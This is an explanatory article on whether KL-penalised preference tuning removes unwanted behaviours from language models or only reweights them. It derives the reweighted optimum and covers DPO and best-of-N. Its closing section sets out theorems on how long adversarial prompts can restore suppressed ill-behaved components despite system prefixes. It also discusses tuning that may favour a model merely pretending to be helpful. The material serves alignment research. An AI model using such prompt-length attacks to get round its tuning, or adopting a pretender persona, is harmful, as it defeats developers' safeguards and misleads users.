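# Does preference tuning with a KL penalty remove behaviours from a language model or only reweight them?

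## Language models as distributions, and what the KL penalty does

A language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next by training on a very large body of text. Preference tuning comes afterwards and raises the probability of answers that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. In most versions, the training objective rewards preferred answers and includes a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. Developers rely on this training to make models less offensive and less harmful. Whether it removes unwanted behaviour or only makes it rarer is a question about probabilities, and stating it exactly requires some mathematics.

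### Text as a table of probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the model as a probability distribution over complete texts. Each possible text has a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. A behaviour is then a set of texts, such as all those in which an answer contains an insult, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those texts.

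A prompt leaves the table as it is and picks out the rows that begin with the prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write ρ for the model, x for the prompt and y for the continuation:

$$\rho(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(xy)}{\rho(x)}$$

Suppose a model assigns a total probability of one in a million to texts that open with a certain question, and one in fifty million to texts that open with that question followed by an insult. After that question, the model produces an insult 2% of the time. A behaviour can therefore be very rare across all texts but fairly common after one particular opening.

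A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned, and it completes documents instead of answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both continuations contain the right name and differ mostly in the text around it.

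### From base model to tuned model

The standard recipe has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the pretrained model to predict the next token, using a small set of well-written answers to questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI models that established the recipe, used about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert.

Developers then train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the network to these comparisons so that it assigns each answer a single number, the reward. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A's reward is 2 higher, the person has an 88% chance of picking A. Rewards only roughly measure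 what people want. When Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time (chance would give 25%). After training, their news summariser copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time, perhaps because labellers found copying easy to check.

In the third stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, usually abbreviated DPO, that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still penalises drift. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the penalty enters the DPO loss implicitly, through a comparison with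 a frozen reference model.

Developers of current systems do more than preference tuning. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which laboratories also train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and then merge about ten specialised models into one. A behaviour may therefore be missing from a deployed product because of another stage, and the claims here cover only the KL-penalised tuning stage.

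### What the penalty measures

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For example, a model might have only two possible replies to a prompt, one polite and one rude. Before tuning, it gives the polite reply 90% of the time and the rude one 10% of the time. After tuning, it gives them 99% and 1% of the time. The divergence of the tuned model from the original is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.144 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one.

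Preference tuning uses the direction with the tuned model first. Write π for the tuned model, π_ref for the reference model (the frozen model from which the penalty measures drift) and r for the reward. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

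where 𝒟 is the collection of training prompts and β, the KL coefficient, sets how heavily drift counts against reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives the same objective and adds that the reference is often the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. That is also the choice in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. So the penalty usually does nothing to preserve what supervised fine-tuning has already changed in the base model. It also applies only on the training prompts, and says nothing directly about prompts of a kind that never came up.

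Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences. In practice the reward also has errors, and a model trained to score highly drifts towards text that the reward wrongly favours. Ziegler and colleagues give a further reason for the penalty, specific to their experiments on style. They asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

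The two-reply model shows the trade. Let the polite reply earn a reward of 1 and the rude one 0.

| Tuned model | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% rude (no change) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1% rude | 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.954 | 0.983 |
| 0% rude | 1.00 | 0.105 | 0.947 | 0.989 |

Deleting the rude reply entirely gives a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.105 nats. In general, if a behaviour has probability p under the reference model, deleting it and rescaling the rest gives a divergence of −log(1 − p), which is close to zero when the behaviour is rare. By contrast, giving any probability to a text that has none under the reference model makes the divergence infinite, so the KL penalty rules out such additions. With the heavier penalty in the table, complete deletion scores worse than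 keeping the rude reply at 1%. With the lighter penalty, it scores better than keeping the reply at 1%, but slightly worse than the exact optimum. That optimum is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, and it gives the rude reply a probability of about five in a million.

A model tuned with a KL penalty can still move far from the original. When the goal was cheerful text, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10 nats over continuations of about 24 tokens. At that divergence, the tuned model's continuations were, on geometric average, about 22,000 times likelier under the tuned model than under the original. This leaves ample room for a strong, consistent shift in tone.

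### Odds, and how evidence moves them

Multiplying a distribution by some factor and rescaling it is also what Bayes' rule does. In its odds form the rule is short:

$$\text{odds after the evidence}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If an archive holds letters by two clerks, one rude and one polite, and the rude clerk wrote one letter in a hundred, the odds that a letter picked at random is his are 1 to 99. If the letter contains a kind of sentence that he writes ten times as often as the polite clerk, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Further sentences of this kind, if they count as independent evidence, raise the probability to just over 50% with the second and 91% with the third. If the rude clerk had written none of the letters, the odds would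 start at zero and stay there, however many such sentences the letter contained.

Both arguments about preference tuning involve evidence that shifts the odds between alternatives. In the Bayesian reading of the KL-penalised objective, the evidence is the reward, which shifts the odds between answers during training. In the theorems on long prompts, the evidence is the prompt, which shifts the odds between an ill-behaved and a well-behaved part of the model each time someone uses it.

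### Support, and three meanings of removal

The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives probability above zero. For an ordinary language model, this set technically includes every output, because the softmax function in the network's last step turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, which are never exactly zero. A network by itself therefore almost never removes a behaviour in the most literal sense of giving it zero probability, though a distribution that does so is easy to define. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Their target distribution gives every text containing a curse zero probability and leaves the proportions among all other texts unchanged. A filter that discards answers containing a curse and samples again produces exactly this distribution.

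In a second, practical sense, a behaviour is removed if it has negligible probability under every prompt in a stated class. A model may meet this standard for questions that ordinary customers ask but not for prompts that an attacker has spent a week refining, or for prompts of a hundred words but not for prompts of fifty thousand. Without a stated class of prompts, a claim of removal in this sense has no definite meaning.

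The last meaning concerns the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In this sense, a behaviour is removed when the model loses the underlying capability, so that neither prompting nor a small amount of further training can bring it back without teaching it anew. This is a stricter condition than the behaviour never appearing under any prompt, because a model might refuse to explain a dangerous procedure however anyone asks and still hold the procedure in its weights. But it does not imply zero probability, since even a model that was never trained on the procedure gives some tiny probability to the exact string of tokens that describes it, as it does to every string.

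Anything short of these is suppression, which lowers a behaviour's probability but not to zero, or leaves the mechanism that produces it in the network. The same tuned model can count as either suppression or removal, depending on which meaning the speaker intends. This ambiguity causes a fair part of the disagreement over preference tuning.

### Where the two arguments came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the KL penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. They applied it to small networks that composed melodies and generated the formulas of drug-like molecules. They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network as the prior, since rules of music theory capture only part of what makes a good tune. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language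 model, with rewards learned from human choices. They also wrote down the form of the optimum and compared their training runs against it. Korbak and colleagues gave that formula its Bayesian interpretation in 2022. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, modelled a language model as a mixture of ill-behaved and well-behaved components. They proved within this framework that an attacker can use long enough prompts to elicit a behaviour that tuning "attenuates" but does not remove altogether.

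Practitioners make a similar, informal version of the first argument. Lambert describes post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, as drawing out and amplifying what is already in the base model. He now expects this to be true only of lighter training recipes, not of the compute-heavy training behind the leading models.

Together, the two mathematical results suggest that ideal tuning leaves every behaviour of the reference model with some probability, and that any behaviour with some probability can return. But each result holds for an idealised object, and a real network may fall short of the optimum or fail to behave like the mixture that Wolf and colleagues assume. When a tuned model no longer shows a behaviour under ordinary prompts, we therefore need evidence to tell whether the behaviour is only less likely, whether it stays negligible under any prompt that someone could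 feasibly write, or whether the weights no longer contain the capability.

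## The proof that the ideal tuned model is a reweighted reference model

The ideal model maximises the KL-penalised objective exactly. The proof assumes that training can set the distribution of answers to each prompt freely, although a real network has less freedom because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Under this assumption, the best model overall is the one that does best on each prompt separately, so we can consider a single prompt and leave x out of the notation.

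### The derivation

Start with the reweighted distribution, which is the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by their total, Z:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

$$r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

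When we substitute this into the KL-penalised objective, J, the terms in π_ref cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so training π cannot change it. The second term penalises π for differing from π\*. KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (this follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, with t set to π\*/π). So the objective has exactly one maximum, at π = π\*, and its value there is β log Z. Korbak and colleagues build on this result. The two KL divergences involved are easy to confuse. The objective penalises divergence from the reference model, and maximising that objective is the same as minimising divergence from π\*.

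Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, gets rid of Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, with the exponential factor as the likelihood ratio. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, however small β is. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the ideal tuned model unchanged.

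If developers fitted the reward to human choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 4 means that people prefer a to b about 98% of the time, or with odds of about 55 to 1. At β = 1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the reference model's odds of a against b by the same 55. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 55 to the tenth power, which is more than 10¹⁷. A small β can therefore make the tuned model favour a far more strongly than people do.

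### A worked example

Suppose that the reference model has three possible answers to a question: a good one, an evasive one and a harmful one.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1 | 0.60 | 0.919 | 0.99997 |
| Evasive | 0 | 0.39 | 0.081 | 0.00003 |
| Harmful | −2 | 0.01 | 0.000038 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Setting β = 0.5 multiplies the three reference probabilities by e², 1 and e⁻⁴, which gives 4.433, 0.39 and 0.00018. Dividing these by their sum, Z, which is about 4.824, gives the fourth column. The probability of the harmful answer falls from one in a hundred to about 0.004%, or one in 26,000. At β = 0.1 it falls to about one in 640 trillion, which is too rare for anyone to see by asking the question repeatedly.

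The identity also shows that if training deleted the harmful answer, which has probability q under π\*, the objective would fall by about βq. At β = 0.5 that is about 0.00002, out of a maximum of 0.787, and at β = 0.1 it is about 10⁻¹⁶. The exact optimum keeps the harmful answer, but a model without it would score almost as well. A training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could therefore leave the answer far less or far more likely than the formula predicts, with almost no change in the objective.

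### What event the update conditions on

A Bayesian update needs an event to condition on. Korbak and colleagues supply one in their appendix, for β = 1 and rewards that never exceed zero. In that case exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1, and it can serve as the probability of an event given the text y. Subtracting the highest reward, r_max, extends the idea to any β and to any reward with a finite maximum. Imagine a judge who accepts answer y with probability

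$$a(y)=e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of accepted answers is

$$P(y\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,a(y')}=\pi^*(y)$$

because the factor exp(−r_max/β) appears above and below the line and cancels. One could produce π\* without any training by drawing answers from the reference model, showing each to the judge and keeping those that pass. In the example at β = 0.5, the judge always accepts the good answer, accepts the evasive one 13.5% of the time and accepts the harmful one 0.25% of the time. About 65% of all draws pass, and the harmful answer makes up 0.004% of those.

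For most rewards the judge is only a device, but for some its approval has a real meaning. Korbak and colleagues take r(y) to be the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π\* is then the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the acceptance probability to the tenth power, which counts the same evidence ten times, as if ten independent judges all had to approve the text. A text with a 99% chance of passing one judge passes all ten about 90% of the time, while a text with a 50% chance passes all ten about once in a thousand.

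Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, count this kind of tuning as conditioning in the same sense as prompting, since both can select part of what the pretrained model would predict. They want this correspondence to hold because they hope to use language models safely as predictors. In *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of the work also posted separately, they suggest building the correspondence into the reward by asking people to estimate the probability that an output has some property and using the log of that estimate.

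Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), distinguishes two claims. The first is that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", because the distribution that maximises its objective is a posterior. The second is the stronger "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" of Hubinger and colleagues, which holds that conditioned models also describe what RLHF produces in practice. The algebra cannot establish this second claim.

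### Why this is variational inference

A posterior is often hard to use even when its formula is simple. Here Z is a sum over every possible text, and there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces exactly π\*. Variational inference, a standard way to handle this difficulty, searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. In preference tuning, the family consists of the distributions that the network can represent. Since J(π) equals a constant minus β D_KL(π‖π\*), any training algorithm that raises J is carrying out this search. When β = 1 and rewards are at or below zero, log Z is the log probability that a random answer from the reference model passes the judge, and J is a lower bound on log Z that statisticians call the evidence lower bound.

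Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate two tasks. Modelling means defining the distribution developers want, and inference means producing text from it, either by training a network or by filtering and steering the original model as it writes. Developers may choose a target that does not capture what people want, or they may approximate a good target badly. If a tuned model still insults people, either mistake could be the cause. In principle, developers could test for the first by sampling from the target with a slow decoding method before doing any training.

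### How far the probability can fall

The formula also gives a lower limit on suppression. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, so it cannot exceed exp(r_max/β). Putting this into the formula for π\* gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\ge\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}\;\ge\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-R/\beta}$$

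If R is finite and β is above zero, an answer has nonzero probability under π\* exactly when it does under the reference model, so the two models have the same support. A behaviour's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that make it up, so any behaviour with nonzero probability under the reference model also keeps some under π\*.

In the example, R is 3, so the floor for the harmful answer is 0.01 × e⁻⁶, or about 0.000025, at β = 0.5, and about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ at β = 0.1. Both actual probabilities are about one and a half times higher.

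How much protection the floor gives a behaviour depends entirely on R/β:

| R/β | Smallest possible multiplier on a behaviour's probability |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At the top of the table, a behaviour that was common before tuning could still turn up in daily use. Further down, tuning has still only reweighted the behaviour, but for practical purposes it has removed it on that prompt. The floor also varies by prompt. A different prompt may give the behaviour a much higher reference probability, and therefore a higher floor. The theorems on long prompts use a related fact.

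The bound also applies to increases, so no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as probable as it was. Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded reward because it limits how far the update can move the model from the pretrained distribution.

This objective preserves support, but not all training does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies an idealised learner that mixes an old behaviour with a new one, each represented by a bell-shaped distribution. If training fits the learner only to examples of the new behaviour, as supervised fine-tuning does, the best weight on the old behaviour is exactly zero, even when the learner already represents both perfectly. The examples never include the old behaviour, so giving it any probability worsens the fit. A recent method, OAPL, instead uses a target equal to a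 frozen reference model multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which can only preserve or reweight what the reference model already contains. Since the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, a behaviour may have lost most of its probability before this protection begins.

### The exception: a hard yes/no filter

The floor disappears when R is infinite. If forbidden answers have a reward of minus infinity and all others a reward of zero, the factor exp(r/β) is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The target that Korbak and colleagues describe for a dialogue system that must never curse has this form:

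$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,b(y)}{Z},\qquad b(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains no curse}\\ 0 & \text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

Their paper defines b the wrong way round, as 1 for texts that contain a curse, which would leave a system that produces only such texts. The next sentence in the paper makes the intended meaning clear. Korbak repeats the slip in his thesis.

Removing only the harmful answer from the three-answer example gives probabilities of 0.606, 0.394 and 0. This distribution has a KL divergence of 0.010 nats from the reference model. The reweighted optimum at β = 0.5 has a divergence of 0.26 nats, yet it still contains the harmful answer. The size of the KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether tuning has removed a behaviour.

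With β above zero, a reward of 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest acts as a soft filter. It multiplies the odds of acceptable answers by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks towards zero, π\* approaches the reference model restricted to acceptable answers, with their proportions intact. If β is exactly zero, all models that produce only acceptable answers get the same reward, so the objective no longer favours the original proportions. In 2021, for example, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman rewarded a model, without a KL penalty, for any text that contained the word "Paris". One mention was enough for the full reward, but the model ended up producing a narrow range of texts that repeated the word as often as possible.

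### DPO and best-of-N sampling

DPO aims at the same π\*. The derivation starts from the expression for the reward given earlier, r(y) = β log Z + β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)). Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so the term β log Z cancels. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), this leaves

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

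DPO replaces π\* in the formula with the model being trained, π, and adjusts π until the formula predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons connect all the possible answers, the best fit is the reweighted reference model.

Both conditions matter for removal. The formula involves only ratios between answers that labellers have compared, so the comparisons do not determine what happens to answers outside the data. If every labeller prefers y₁ to y₂, the fit keeps improving as the ratio between them grows, without limit. The implied reward gap is then infinite, and the floor is zero. An ideal DPO run on such data would remove y₂ completely, but a real run stops after finitely many steps and leaves it some probability.

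Best-of-N sampling needs no training at all. The reference model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Suppose that no two answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the total reference probability of answers that score no higher than y, and G(y) the total for answers that score strictly lower. Answer y wins when all N draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself:

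$$\pi_N(y)=F(y)^N-G(y)^N$$

With N = 4, best-of-N sampling gives the three answers in the example probabilities of 0.974, 0.026 and 10⁻⁸. This also reweights the reference model and preserves its support, because any answer y that the reference model can produce has a probability π_ref(y)ᴺ of being drawn all N times. It can make an answer at most N times as probable as before. But the weights depend on the rewards only through their ranking. Lowering the harmful answer's reward from −2 to −200 would leave its best-of-4 probability at 10⁻⁸, but would reduce its probability under the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.5 by a further factor of e³⁹⁶.

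### Whether the reference model deserves its place

When Korbak presented the argument in a forum post, researchers who accepted the mathematics disagreed about why anyone should want its result. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, agreed that separating modelling from inference was valuable, but thought developers should often aim for a zero-entropy policy, a model that always gives its single best answer. He considered staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack". He argued that if people want ten varied samples, the reward should include variety, and that closeness to web text is a roundabout way to get it. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring during training and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

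Another commenter distinguished tasks like weather forecasting, where the forecaster should spread probability over several outcomes, from tasks like finding the shortest path through a maze, where the user wants the right path every time. Korbak and colleagues would not want a model to produce only the top-scoring text, even with a perfect reward. They think a full distribution is useful even when a task seems to have one best output, as in translation, because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty and because methods that draw on the whole distribution often find better outputs than the single most probable one.

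The disagreement matters for removal because a zero-entropy policy gives every answer to a prompt except the chosen one a probability of zero, and so removes all the others. The ideal tuned model keeps every answer the reference model could give because β is above zero. Someone who regards the penalty as a temporary aid therefore has no reason to treat the survival of unwanted behaviour as a permanent feature of tuning.

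Korbak replied to Christiano that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, so a reward model would only have to judge modest adjustments to it, not arbitrary text. Another reply was that, if the aim is to predict the world well, staying close to the data is the principled choice, because the penalty allows the feedback to be read as a condition on the model's predictions. Korbak conceded to a commenter who was thinking about future agents that much depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

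In his thesis, Korbak gives a firmer answer based on safety. He argues that developers will never be certain they have the right reward, and that a highly capable agent may find unexpected ways to maximise a wrong one. Staying near human text could keep such an agent understandable and stop it from acting in ways no human would contemplate. This is a good reason to keep the penalty even if one shares Christiano's goal, but the penalty also preserves some probability for whatever is bad in human text.

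Developers often train models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change in each update. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, expected that developers who tuned PPO appropriately could drop the KL term from the reward entirely, at least while they optimise models only lightly. Korbak found this plausible, but said that step limits and early stopping are implicit KL penalties and can still count as updating a prior.

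PPO's limit on each update is not mathematically equivalent to an explicit KL penalty. It restricts the distance between one version of the model and the next, but many small steps can add up to a large change. Without a penalty on total drift, the model that maximises the objective still produces only the highest-scoring answers, and the result of training depends on when it stops. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result holds for implicit penalties, but they suspect that the difference may not matter much in practice. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score for a given KL divergence but did not improve the true reward. They also note that this evidence concerns how much reward a model gets, whereas they are interested in how it generalises.

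Some developers now leave the penalty out, and the proof does not cover their training runs. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* plots one such run, on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the KL divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates.

### Rewards that fit more than one explanation

Even if tuning does amount to conditioning, developers may not know what they have conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model tuned for helpfulness. It might be the pretrained model conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI", but it might equally be conditioned on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "The following text is helpful", since all three fit a high reward. They also suggest that a model human raters reward for beautiful images might learn to predict either a more beautiful world or what those particular raters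 find beautiful.

This is consistent with the proof that π\* is unique. The formula fixes the probability of every answer for a given prompt and reward, but developers compute rewards only for the prompts they train on. A sincere helper and a pretender can answer those prompts identically and still answer others differently.

Under the odds formula, such look-alikes can gain share. Suppose the reference model writes as a sincerely helpful author 20% of the time, as a pretender 2% of the time and as an unhelpful author 78% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the text from each of the first two and 10% from the third. After conditioning, the sincere author's share is 65%, the pretender's is 6.5% and the unhelpful author's is 28%. The update has more than tripled the unwanted pretender's share because the pretender's text passes as often as the sincere author's. The odds of the sincere author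 to the pretender remain 10 to 1, and making β smaller would not change them.

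## Theorems on bringing a behaviour back with a long prompt

In the example with three kinds of author, tuning changed the share of the model's text that each author wrote. A prompt can shift these shares again, for example if it contains sentences that the pretender writes far more often than the others. Wolf and colleagues prove how much text such a shift requires, for models that meet certain conditions.

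### Behaviour scores and the two components

Wolf and colleagues use a function that scores every sentence on one behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. On politeness, an insult might score −1 and a courteous refusal close to +1. They measure a model's behaviour after a prompt by the average score of the next sentence it would write. For a level γ below zero, they call a model γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every margin ε above zero, some prompt brings this average below γ + ε.

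They write the model P as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

Here s is a whole sequence of sentences, and the mixture weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. Sampling from the mixture is like picking one of two writers at the start of a document and having that writer finish it.

Anyone can split a model in this way. Wolf and colleagues suggest sorting the sources of the training text into ill-behaved and well-behaved groups, each of which defines a component. But their main theorem applies only to splits with two further properties, which many splits lack.

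One condition is persistence, which requires the average score of P₋ to be γ or lower after every possible prompt. A writer who insults strangers online but sends kind letters of condolence would fail this condition, because the prompt could be the start of such a letter, which he would continue kindly. The proof, however, only requires P₋ to stay ill-behaved after the particular prompt it constructs.

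The other is distinguishability, κ. For text s of any length that P₋ has written,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_-}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_-(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]>\kappa$$

In words, each further sentence by P₋ carries, on average, more than κ nats of evidence that P₋ and not P₊ is the writer. (The original paper uses the letter β for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

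### How many sentences it takes

After a prompt s, the model's next sentence comes from P₋ with some weight w and from P₊ with weight 1 − w. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Now suppose P₋ generates n sentences. The log of the likelihood ratio on the right is a sum of n terms, one for each sentence. Each term has an expected value above κ, so the sum has an expected value above κn. For some sequence of n sentences, the sum must be at least that large, so there is a prompt that multiplies the odds by at least exp(κn).

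The remaining step turns odds into behaviour. The model's average score after the prompt differs from that of P₋ by (1 − w) times the gap between the two components, and scores between −1 and +1 can differ by at most 2. So the difference is at most

$$2(1-w)\;\le\;\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,e^{-\kappa n}$$

To push this below ε, it is enough to take

$$n=\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\Big)$$

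and this is the length in Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues. (Log 2 would do in place of log 4. The published proof leaves a factor of two to spare.)

Suppose α is one in a million and κ is 5, which is at the low end of the range they estimated for Llama models. A prompt that gains exactly κ per sentence has the following effect:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of P₋ to P₊ | Weight of P₋ |
| --- | --- | --- |
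| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 4 | 485 | 99.8% |

With ε = 0.01, the formula also gives four sentences after rounding up. The change is abrupt. Someone testing prompts of one and two sentences would see a well-behaved model with an occasional lapse, but a third sentence would make the bad component dominant.

Making the bad component rarer is a weak defence because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from one in a million to one in a trillion adds fewer than three sentences. Tuning might even shorten the prompt if it raises κ while lowering α. For example, if α falls from 1% to one in a million but κ rises from 1 to 5, P₋ reaches even odds after about 2.8 sentences' worth of evidence, compared with about 4.6 before tuning. Wolf and colleagues offer this as an open conjecture about RLHF, and their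 measurements give it some tentative support.

The argument so far shows only that a suitable prompt exists. For a stronger result they add a condition on how much the evidence varies, namely that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio over n sentences stays below nv² for some constant v. Then a prompt that P₋ writes at random succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once its length exceeds both

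$$\frac{2}{\kappa}\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4v^2}{\kappa^2\delta}$$

If v is half of κ, ten sentences are enough for a 90% chance of success in the example. So under these conditions most long texts by the bad component work as prompts, and an attacker who could sample from it would not need to search for a rare string. In practice nobody can extract P₋ from a model, so the experiments substitute a second model fine-tuned on examples of the bad behaviour.

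### Prefixes, conversations and best-of-N

Developers often place a fixed text, such as instructions to be helpful and polite, before anything the user writes. In the mixture model, this prefix is evidence for P₊, which the user's prompt has to outweigh. Wolf and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the required prompt length grows in proportion to the prefix length, plus a smaller term for chance variation that grows with the square root of the prefix length. If sentences from either component carry about the same amount of evidence, a ten-sentence prefix requires about ten more sentences of prompt.

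This theorem makes stronger assumptions about the components. They must remain distinguishable after any text that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and P₋ must always be more likely than P₊ to write such a sentence. The prefix must also be text generated by P₊, whereas developers write instructions themselves. An instruction might work differently from evidence, by making even the ill-behaved component behave well, but the persistence condition assumes this cannot happen.

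In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the context. A user who asks outright for a racist remark will probably get a refusal, which raises the odds of P₊ for the next turn. Under Theorem 3, the user must therefore supply enough extra text to offset all of the model's replies, though they can spread it over many turns. A single long prompt requires less text because it shifts the odds before the model replies.

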